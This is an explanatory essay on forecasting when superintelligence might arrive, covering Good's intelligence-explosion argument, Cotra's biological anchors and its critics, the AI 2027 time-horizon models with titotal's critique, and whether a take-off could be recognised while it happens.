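# Why it is hard to derive a date for superintelligence from mechanisms, and whether a take-off can be recognised while it happens

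## What a mechanism-based timeline is and what counts as a take-off

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system, not yet built, that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Since the 1960s people have argued that ASI could follow quickly once machines can do the research that improves machines, and forecasters have tried to turn that argument into a date. A mechanism-based timeline is a date that a forecaster calculates by writing down a causal model of how AI gets better and filling in its quantities. This is hard because nobody has been able to measure several of those quantities well. A take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and it is unclear whether people could recognise one before it was largely over.

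### Good's argument

The causal idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and people still use the name for very rapid, accelerating AI progress that comes from AI doing AI research. Good (1962) had already sketched a way to reach it, starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to reach that of a baby, and a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how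 it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Good's argument explains why an intelligence explosion would happen, but not how fast. It doesn't specify how long one redesign takes, or whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. Good did offer a date. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes him as thinking it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected it to come from a better understanding of the human brain. The century ended without such a machine, which counts against his date but has little bearing on his argument.

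### Ways of dating advanced AI

Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the methods for RAND, a US policy research organisation. (Language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked and revised, and they do not claim to have made a systematic review.)

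The simplest method is to extend a trend line. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Sarma and colleagues estimate that if this continued, AI agents could carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a cruder extrapolation based on revenue. Frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, they would earn $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. The forecasters admit that this method is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but they still give it some weight. Neither extrapolation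 shows whether the causes of the trend will last.

Surveys rely on expert judgement instead of a trend line. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. Experts know the systems but have no track record on this question. Analysts who studied a small set of older predictions also found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they make the prediction. Forecasting platforms, which pool the guesses of many volunteers, react faster to news. On Metaculus, for example, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

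A scenario is a detailed story of one possible course of events, with or without a probability attached. An example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasts in general are most useful as scenarios, and compare them to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely they are.

A causal model takes the trend apart and asks what produces it. To yield a date, it needs four things:

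1. A starting point: what AI can do now, on some scale.
2. A driver that somebody measures. The usual choice is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.
3. A rule linking the driver to capability, so that a given amount of growth in the one buys a known amount of the other.
4. An end point that people could recognise on arrival.

In the AI Futures Model, the starting point is the time horizon of current systems, the driver is effective compute, and the first end point is the full automation of coding at a leading AI company. The rule linking time horizon to full automation is the weak part. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would. Kokotajlo had earlier wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success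 would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. The group also acknowledges that data support only some of the model's parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

A causal model still relies on judgement, but it splits one large guess into several smaller, explicit ones. A critic who disagrees with one of them can change it and see how far the date moves. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to a single estimate can shift the result of one well-known older model by decades, and that nobody outside has systematically replicated that model.

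### The milestones, and where a take-off begins

The AI Futures Project marks the path with a series of milestones:

- An automated coder is an AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the job of the best human AI researcher faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Beyond coding, this takes what the forecasters call research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The December 2025 model relaxes the milestone and asks only that the AI match the best researchers.
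- A top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a test, the forecasters ask whether it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.
- ASI must stand above the best humans by twice the distance that separates the best humans from the median professional.

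The later milestones are harder to recognise than the first. A company's managers could have a fair idea of whether they would rather give up their programmers or their AI, even if no company will test this. But a later milestone depends on twice the distance between the best and the median professional across virtually all cognitive work, and nobody has a scale for measuring that.

"Take-off" has a similar problem, because people define it differently. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called a take-off slow if this took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth in his 2018 definition, which calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. That would still be extremely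 fast by historical standards. A two-year take-off could therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. The definition also affects who can recognise a take-off. Economic statisticians could watch for Christiano's doublings, but Bostrom's period may begin with a system that a company has not yet released.

### How far apart the forecasts are

By 2026 forecasters' dates differed by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May of that year. The median expert put an 80% chance on AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80%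 chance, and their median year on the same assumption was 2047.

The condition is easy to leave out when repeating the estimate, but it affects the date. Multiplying the medians, a rough way to combine them, gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so without the condition the chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought this somewhat too fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

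Definitions account for some of the gap. The Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It counts as existing only when more than half of the panel agree that it does. TED-AI sets a higher standard of skill but requires neither a commercial release nor anyone's agreement. A company could hold such a system for months before selling it, and experts could argue for longer about whether it counts as AGI. Those delays might explain a few years of the gap, but probably not twenty.

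In other comparisons, the wording of the question makes a much larger difference. When Grace and colleagues asked their researchers about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the median forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this gap to deployment, since full automation of labour requires firms to use the machines. But according to the AI Futures Project, the question was when occupations would become "fully automatable", and a machine that beats people at every task would seem to meet that condition already. Much of the 69-year gap therefore looks like an effect of phrasing, which is a reason to distrust both numbers. Metaculus's definition of AGI raises a different problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, it requires robotics, which an AI good at remote work might lack, but doesn't require long-running independent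 work or new scientific insight.

People also forecast different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because economic effects can lag a capability by many years. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains.

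Apart from all this, the groups disagree about facts, as some of the Institute's other questions show. The Institute asked all of them when an AI model would reach an 80% success rate on the same benchmark, METR's software tasks of eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among the experts, 2028 among the superforecasters and 2037 among the general public. The experts also expected the longest task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is only one data point, but it suggests that progress was faster than the panel expected.

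Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and roughly half from the uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts. Sarma and colleagues trace the factual dispute to a few questions: whether larger versions of current methods are enough for AGI, how fast the economy would absorb it, and whether AI that does AI research would compress years of progress into months or run into shortages of computing power, data and ideas. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

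### What "visible only in retrospect" can mean

The claim that a take-off would be visible only in retrospect can mean four different things, and what anyone could do about it depends on which of them is true.

Taken literally, the claim is that no evidence of a take-off exists beforehand. This would be true if a single project's AI went from ordinary to vastly superhuman within days, with nothing unusual in the earlier record. Christiano's picture rules that out, because AI would speed up AI research slightly before it did so modestly, and modestly before it did so dramatically. By November 2026 the literal claim was already hard to defend, because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate may be wrong, and progress could still jump suddenly, but some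 evidence would have preceded any take-off that followed.

Available evidence can also be too weak to settle anything. METR's researchers would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which could mean a mild speed-up or a drastic one. Kokotajlo had the same difficulty with the time-horizon data, which rose faster after 2024. He thought this could be the early part of a curve heading for infinity, but more likely companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), giving a boost that would fade. The data can't distinguish these explanations until the curves they predict separate. More data would help, but longer tasks cost more to build and to time humans on, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less have given up measuring by 2027.

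A third possibility is that insiders have the evidence and outsiders do not. AI companies do not publish their internal productivity figures or records of code changes, which are the most direct evidence of how much research AI is doing. Disclosure might fix this, but better statistics would not. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic's unreleased models undermine the argument that progress stepped up once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at released models could still make that argument. Even with the unreleased models included, some findings behind METR's conclusions remained redacted.

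Finally, everyone may have the evidence and still disagree about what it shows. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and concluded that on real research tasks the systems fall far short of the influential forecasts, by a margin that grows every month. Lifland and colleagues looked at METR's estimate and moved their dates earlier. The disagreement is partly about access, since Naam used little Anthropic data because Anthropic had not released any of comparable detail. Full disclosure would not resolve all of it, because the two sides also differ over which measurements count.

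One remedy is to agree on the signs in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise any assumption of a long timeline once AI completes multi-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Without such an agreement, the Institute's 2050 is a forecast of when most of a panel will concede that AGI exists, which could be years after the system is built.

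## Biological anchors: dating AI from the computation of the brain

Ajeya Cotra wrote the first detailed mechanism-based timeline in 2020, as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The foundation's beliefs about the date had practical consequences because it had about $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, then asked how much computation it would take to train an AI to a comparable level and when a developer could afford that much. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that the work might contain errors and did not represent the foundation's institutional view.

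Her forecast was for transformative AI, a model that, if people ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a lower threshold than ASI.

### From the brain to a probability by year

Cotra based the forecast on computation partly because it seemed to be the main constraint. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary written with Cotra's feedback, researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades before they had enough computing power to make them work. Computation is also easy to count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, while data and algorithms have no such standard unit.

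The calculation starts with the brain's processing speed. Neurons don't do arithmetic, so researchers have to convert their activity into an equivalent number of operations per second. Earlier estimates ranged from 10¹³ to 2×10¹⁶, and Cotra's central estimate for an AI with the brain's processing power was about 10¹⁶.

Such an AI would still need training, and it isn't obvious what in biology corresponds to that. Cotra used six candidates, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. That is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁶ operations per second it comes to 10²⁵ FLOP. Cotra set her median for this anchor 1,000 times higher, because human engineering is usually less efficient than nature, and because a very low figure would have meant that AI systems of 2019 already had a good chance of being transformative. At the other extreme,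 the evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each computing on average as much as a nematode worm.

Three more anchors ask what it would take to train an artificial neural network with the brain's processing power:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

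The seconds here are subjective ones: the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra called the middle term the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience a developer needs before it is clear whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word of a text, about a second is enough. For learning to manage a long project, it might take months. She estimated the last term from experiments on smaller networks, which suggested that the data needed grows as N⁰·⁸, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). For a brain-sized network, she arrived at about 3×10¹⁴ parameters and 2.2×10¹³ data points. With a horizon of nine hours, or about 3×10⁴ seconds, the product is:

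10¹⁶ × 3×10⁴ × 2.2×10¹³ ≈ 7×10³³ FLOP

The full model uses ranges instead of single values, and its central figure for medium horizons is a few times higher. The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. But each data point lasts years, because a genome's effects on survival and reproduction take that long to appear.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
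|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁷ | 20% |
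| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | Even the anchors together ask for too little | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement. The economist David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* mainly criticises this "ecumenical" approach, because the anchors are rival answers that span 13 orders of magnitude, so most of them must be badly wrong. If one adds up the weights, starting with the anchor that requires the least computation, they reach half the total among the medium horizons, at very roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train, about twelve orders of magnitude less.

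Cotra expected three trends to close it:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, down to a limit that depends on the anchor.

For each year, the model then gives the probability that the largest affordable training run meets the requirement. This probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It passed 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to a median of 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also tried conservative and aggressive assumptions that she found defensible, which gave medians of 2090 and 2040 respectively, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

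### How far a thousandfold error moves the date

If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than Cotra thought, reaching it takes about ten more doublings. With algorithms improving at the middle of her range, the three trends together give 1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/2.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, so the date moves 10 ÷ 1.3, or about 7.7 years, later. Once spending reaches its ceiling, only 0.8 doublings a year remain, and the same error delays the date by about 12 years.

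The same arithmetic roughly reproduces her median. Twelve orders of magnitude are 40 doublings, which take 31 years at 1.3 a year, and 31 years from 2020 is 2051. (This leaves out both the faster growth in spending that she expected before 2025 and the later ceiling, which pull in opposite directions.)

The forecast date is not very sensitive to the anchors, strange as they are. If the estimate of the brain's speed is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only two or three years. An error in one of the growth rates changes the date more, because it affects every year of the forecast.

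### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that no "fire alarm" would make people agree that AGI was near, rejected the whole method in 2021. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* is an invented dialogue between himself and a series of forecasters who had used biology to predict when AI would arrive.

In the earliest of these forecasts, the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by 2010 and expected strong AI at around that time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. In 2001, Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2×10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Around 2006, someone on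 the internet estimated the computation of evolution instead, got about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky also included his own teenage forecast from 1999, which gave 2020 as the most realistic date.

Yudkowsky thought they had all made the same mistake of using the brain's computation to estimate what AGI will need. The brain shows what evolution's design needs, which is little guide to what an unknown algorithm will need. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. People can graph only the first of these. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and AGI becomes possible when the available computing power meets it. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer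 with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for that, and Yudkowsky argued that they use computation differently too.

Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky doubted that such a rate could account for new ideas. He applied the assumption to the 15 years before 2021, over which it implies about a 50-fold improvement. Researchers using the methods of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with 50 times the computing power it used. Yet in 2006 researchers were only beginning to find ways to train networks with many layers, and more computing power alone would not have solved that problem. Moravec had not foreseen a similar change. In 1988, programmers mostly wrote an AI program and ran it, so he had little reason to include the computation for a huge training phase.

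Yudkowsky also found the date suspicious. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050, which fits Platt's law, a half-serious rule named after the writer Charles Platt, which says that forecasters always predict strong AI will arrive in thirty years.

### Bound or best guess

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim the report did not make, and quoted passages in which Cotra considers other routes to transformative AI. She argues there that once developers can afford one route, somebody will have taken either that route or a cheaper one. On this argument, the estimate is a soft upper limit on the date, and a new kind of algorithm would only make the date earlier. Karnofsky had defended the method on the same ground in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*,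 while agreeing with most of the criticisms he had heard of its details.

The argument holds only if the computation-heavy route would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and expected a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably succeed, given enough computation and decades of further innovation. This was a disagreement that later evidence could test, unlike much of the argument over the anchors.

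A second difficulty is that the argument supports an upper limit, whereas Cotra used 2050 as a median. She recognised that routes needing less computation should make her probabilities too low. But she expected shortages of data, testing and regulatory approval to cause delays, especially in the near term, and judged that the two effects roughly cancelled. She admitted that she was combining many considerations in her head, so the final step from the model to her best guess was intuition.

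If we can learn nothing from the brain about how much computation AGI needs, Yudkowsky can't use the brain to argue that Cotra's date is too late. He conceded this in the dialogue. He held that we can learn very little about the date from the method, and he expected AGI sooner for other reasons.

Karnofsky thought Moravec had done rather well. Moravec's range, allowing for error, was about 2010 to 2020. Most people in 1988 would have said AI was a long way off, and if it arrived between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, Moravec would have been much closer than they were. Karnofsky also doubted that past forecasts fit Platt's law, and pointed out that people who accepted Cotra's analysis had median forecasts ranging from under 15 years to his own 40. This is a fair defence of Moravec's date, but it gives less support to his method, since a forecast can be nearly right for the wrong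 reasons.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The most important change was to the end point. She had imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including science, but now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research. Suppose people would need ten years to get from some stage to an AI scientist. If the AI available at that stage speeds up this work tenfold, the ten years shrink to one. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. And AI research gives quick feedback, which made her put more weight on short horizons.

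Some of her other changes were more mundane. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, and correcting this brings the date forward by about two and a half years at the rates above. Language models had also kept improving as developers scaled them up, which had not been certain.

In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla result showed that developers could get better models from the same computation by using smaller networks and more data. It found that the best amount of data grows in proportion to the network's size, N, rather than to N⁰·⁸. Because Cotra fixed the size of the network by reference to the brain, this raised her estimate of the data required and pushed her date later. A commenter on Cotra's update objected that a more efficient way to train models is hardly a reason to expect AGI later. The objection seems right, and it supports Yudkowsky's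 complaint about tying an unknown design to the brain.

Another commenter asked Cotra whether she still thought that algorithms took 2.5 years to double in efficiency, since newer data suggested one year. In her list of changes, Cotra allowed for growing investment to speed up research, but she did not give a new estimate of the current rate, which turned out to be the most important number in the model.

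### Which inputs proved wrong

By 2026 there were six years of data to compare with the forecast. Alexander went through them in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), relying on a 2025 review by John Crox. Crox had examined a 2023 successor model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which added AI's own contribution to AI research, and had compared its inputs and Cotra's with Epoch AI's data. The relevant quantity is growth in effective compute. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, on Alexander's account, and it grew 10.7-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 calculated above, presumably because it includes the rapid growth in spending before 2025.)

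| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years per factor of 1,000 | Years to close a gap of 10¹² | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold: Cotra's rates after 2025 | 7.7 | 31 | 2051 |
| 3.6-fold: expected, as Alexander reports it | 5.4 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold: Epoch AI's data | 2.9 | 12 | 2032 |

These dates come from simple division, but they are close to those from the full models. Davidson's model gave a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into that model, the median moved to 2030.

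Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the enormous construction of data centres. She left out the lengthening of training runs, which had a modest effect. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured figure was 3. Correcting that number alone raises annual growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold and moves the date in the table from 2042 to 2033.

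Cotra based her estimate mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she thought researchers had been optimising directly for that narrow test, which nobody could do for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. If she had kept the 16 months, the date in the table would have been about 2038, so the longer halving time accounts for roughly four of the nine years. The rest comes from the choice of test. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part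 of the model.

Nobody had built AGI by the time of the retrospective, so the forecast date could not yet be proved wrong. The growth rates have been measured, although algorithmic progress is hard to measure. But Alexander judges the date by comparing it with other forecasts. He writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that informed opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 the same year, though for a demanding definition of AGI.

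The requirement is still largely untested. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, it reaches about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026, which is more than the lifetime anchor's median but far less than the 10³² for short horizons. Alexander thinks METR's results already rule out horizons of seconds, since AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours and have not become AGI. But METR's time horizon describes a finished model, while Cotra's describes its training, and a model trained largely on one-second predictions might still learn to do day-long tasks. If anything, METR's results fit Cotra's later view that short-horizon training could achieve a lot.

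Yudkowsky's objection has had a mixed record. He expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander finds that none had done so by 2026. The largest change Alexander identifies came around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation to reason before they answer, and he doesn't think it was big enough to upset a calculation that spans twelve orders of magnitude. Scaled-up language models also went much further than Yudkowsky had predicted. But Yudkowsky was probably right that 2050 was too late. He had reasoned that either the current methods would succeed early or people would find better ones, and so far the first seems to be happening.

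Two critics came closer to the actual fault. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, mainly the continued fall in hardware prices, and mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms had little support. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticised her for using single values for the growth rates, though she had used wide ranges for the anchors. As a result, nearly all the uncertainty in her forecast came from the anchors, and the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters favoured by 2026.

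## AI 2027 and its revisions: dating the automation of coding

By 2025, forecasters could measure which tasks AI systems already completed and extend the trend, which was a more direct way to estimate how far AI had to go than comparing it with the brain. The AI Futures Project did this for *AI 2027*, its month-by-month story of AI becoming superintelligent in 2027, and published a forecast of when AI would automate coding alongside the story.

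AI 2027 puts the intelligence explosion earlier than most of the team expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on the story. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing the date would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's text, suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

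AI 2027 forecast a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. To qualify, the AI had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, with 30 copies of each, all working 30 times faster. In December 2025 the main milestone became the automated coder, which is somewhat less demanding.

### Extending the time horizon

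One of the forecasters' two methods started from METR's time horizons, which METR had just begun to publish. It had four steps:

1. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would have. They used METR's 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% one because the AI has to succeed more reliably.
2. Extend the trend from the current horizon until it reaches that length.
3. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap enough.
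4. Shorten the total, because AI would speed up research along the way.

They repeated the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from a range, to get a spread of dates. The choice in step 1 was a matter of judgement. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

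The group published its code but almost no equations. In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the formulas. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist.) If the horizon doubles at a fixed interval, it grows exponentially:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/T₀)

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the doubling time and t is the time since the start. The forecasters' central values were 15 minutes for H₀ and 4.5 months for T₀.

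They gave roughly equal weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If α is this reduction (0.1), the time needed for n doublings is:

t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

With the central values, the curve runs as follows, counting 2,000 working hours to a year:

| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Horizon afterwards |
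|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 30 minutes |
| 2nd | 4.1 | 8.6 | 1 hour |
| 3rd | 3.6 | 12.2 | 2 hours |
| 10th | 1.7 | 29.3 | 1.5 months |
| 20th | 0.6 | 39.5 | 130 years |
| 30th | 0.2 | 43.1 | 130,000 years |

However many doublings there are, their total time never exceeds T₀/α, which is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. All the infinitely many doublings fit into that period, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of it. For a curve that starts in April 2025, this is January 2029. Solving for the horizon gives:

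H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(−6.6)

The exponent is ln 2 / ln(1 − α), which is about −6.6 when α is 0.1. The bracket reaches zero after 45 months. Beyond that, the formula gives no sensible value, and titotal got a complex number after entering the year 2030. The forecasters never used the formula that far because they stopped following the curve once it reached the horizon of a superhuman coder.

The choice of curve also determines how much the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic matters. Lifland's ten years is 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 months. On the exponential curve, the horizon takes 45 months to reach 1.5 months and 73 months to reach ten years, so their dates differ by more than two years. On the superexponential curve, it takes 29 and 37 months, so their dates differ by eight months. These figures don't include the adjustment in step 4, which brings all the dates earlier.

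### Adding up the gaps

The forecasters preferred their other method, which began with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks for AI. They estimated when AI would saturate it, meaning that scores would get about as high as they can go. An AI that did this still couldn't replace a company's engineers, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. So they estimated how long it would take to close each gap between such an AI and a superhuman coder, and added these times to the date of saturation:

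arrival = date of saturation + time to close gap 1 + time to close gap 2 + …

This avoids having to say which time horizon counts as full automation. But a benchmark gives evidence only about the first term, and the other terms depend largely on judgement about abilities it doesn't test. The forecasters later accepted that they had combined the pieces badly, especially the RE-Bench and time-horizon parts. Most of the later argument has been about the simpler time-horizon method.

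### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal's main complaint was that the forecasters hadn't justified the superexponential curve. "Superexponential" only means faster than exponential, and infinitely many curves fit that description. The forecasters had picked one that always reaches infinity, and had set α at exactly 10% in every run, without explaining why. They had also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although METR's data had visible error bars.

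The limit T₀/α doesn't depend on the starting horizon. As titotal put it, even if an AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and a superhuman coder needed one of a trillion years, the curve would still reach that horizon by the end of 2029. A Reddit user tried something similar, changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because many runs used the exponential curve.

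Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings short of 15 minutes. At a steady 4.5 months each, these doublings would take more than 13 years, but on the superexponential curve they delay the 1.5-month horizon by only 15 months. The test is somewhat unfair, because anyone who found that AI had such a short horizon would presumably change their other estimates too. Still, it shows that the curve's date depends almost entirely on T₀ and α, and the forecasters had no measurement of α.

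They had offered several reasons for the curve. One was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is, so if anything it counts against the curve, and Lifland agreed to remove it. Another was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. This matches a 10% reduction per doubling, since 0.9⁶ is about a half, but titotal doubted the premise because language models depend heavily on examples, and there are many tutorials and worked examples for short tasks but few for long ones.

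The forecasters also pointed to METR's finding that horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. titotal thought this could equally be a faster exponential, or a temporary boost from training models to act as agents. Later data were also ambiguous. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, two doublings would have shortened 185 days to about 150, close to the 2025 figure. But a single switch to a faster exponential would fit just as well. Greenblatt thought it unlikely that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by the start of 2028.

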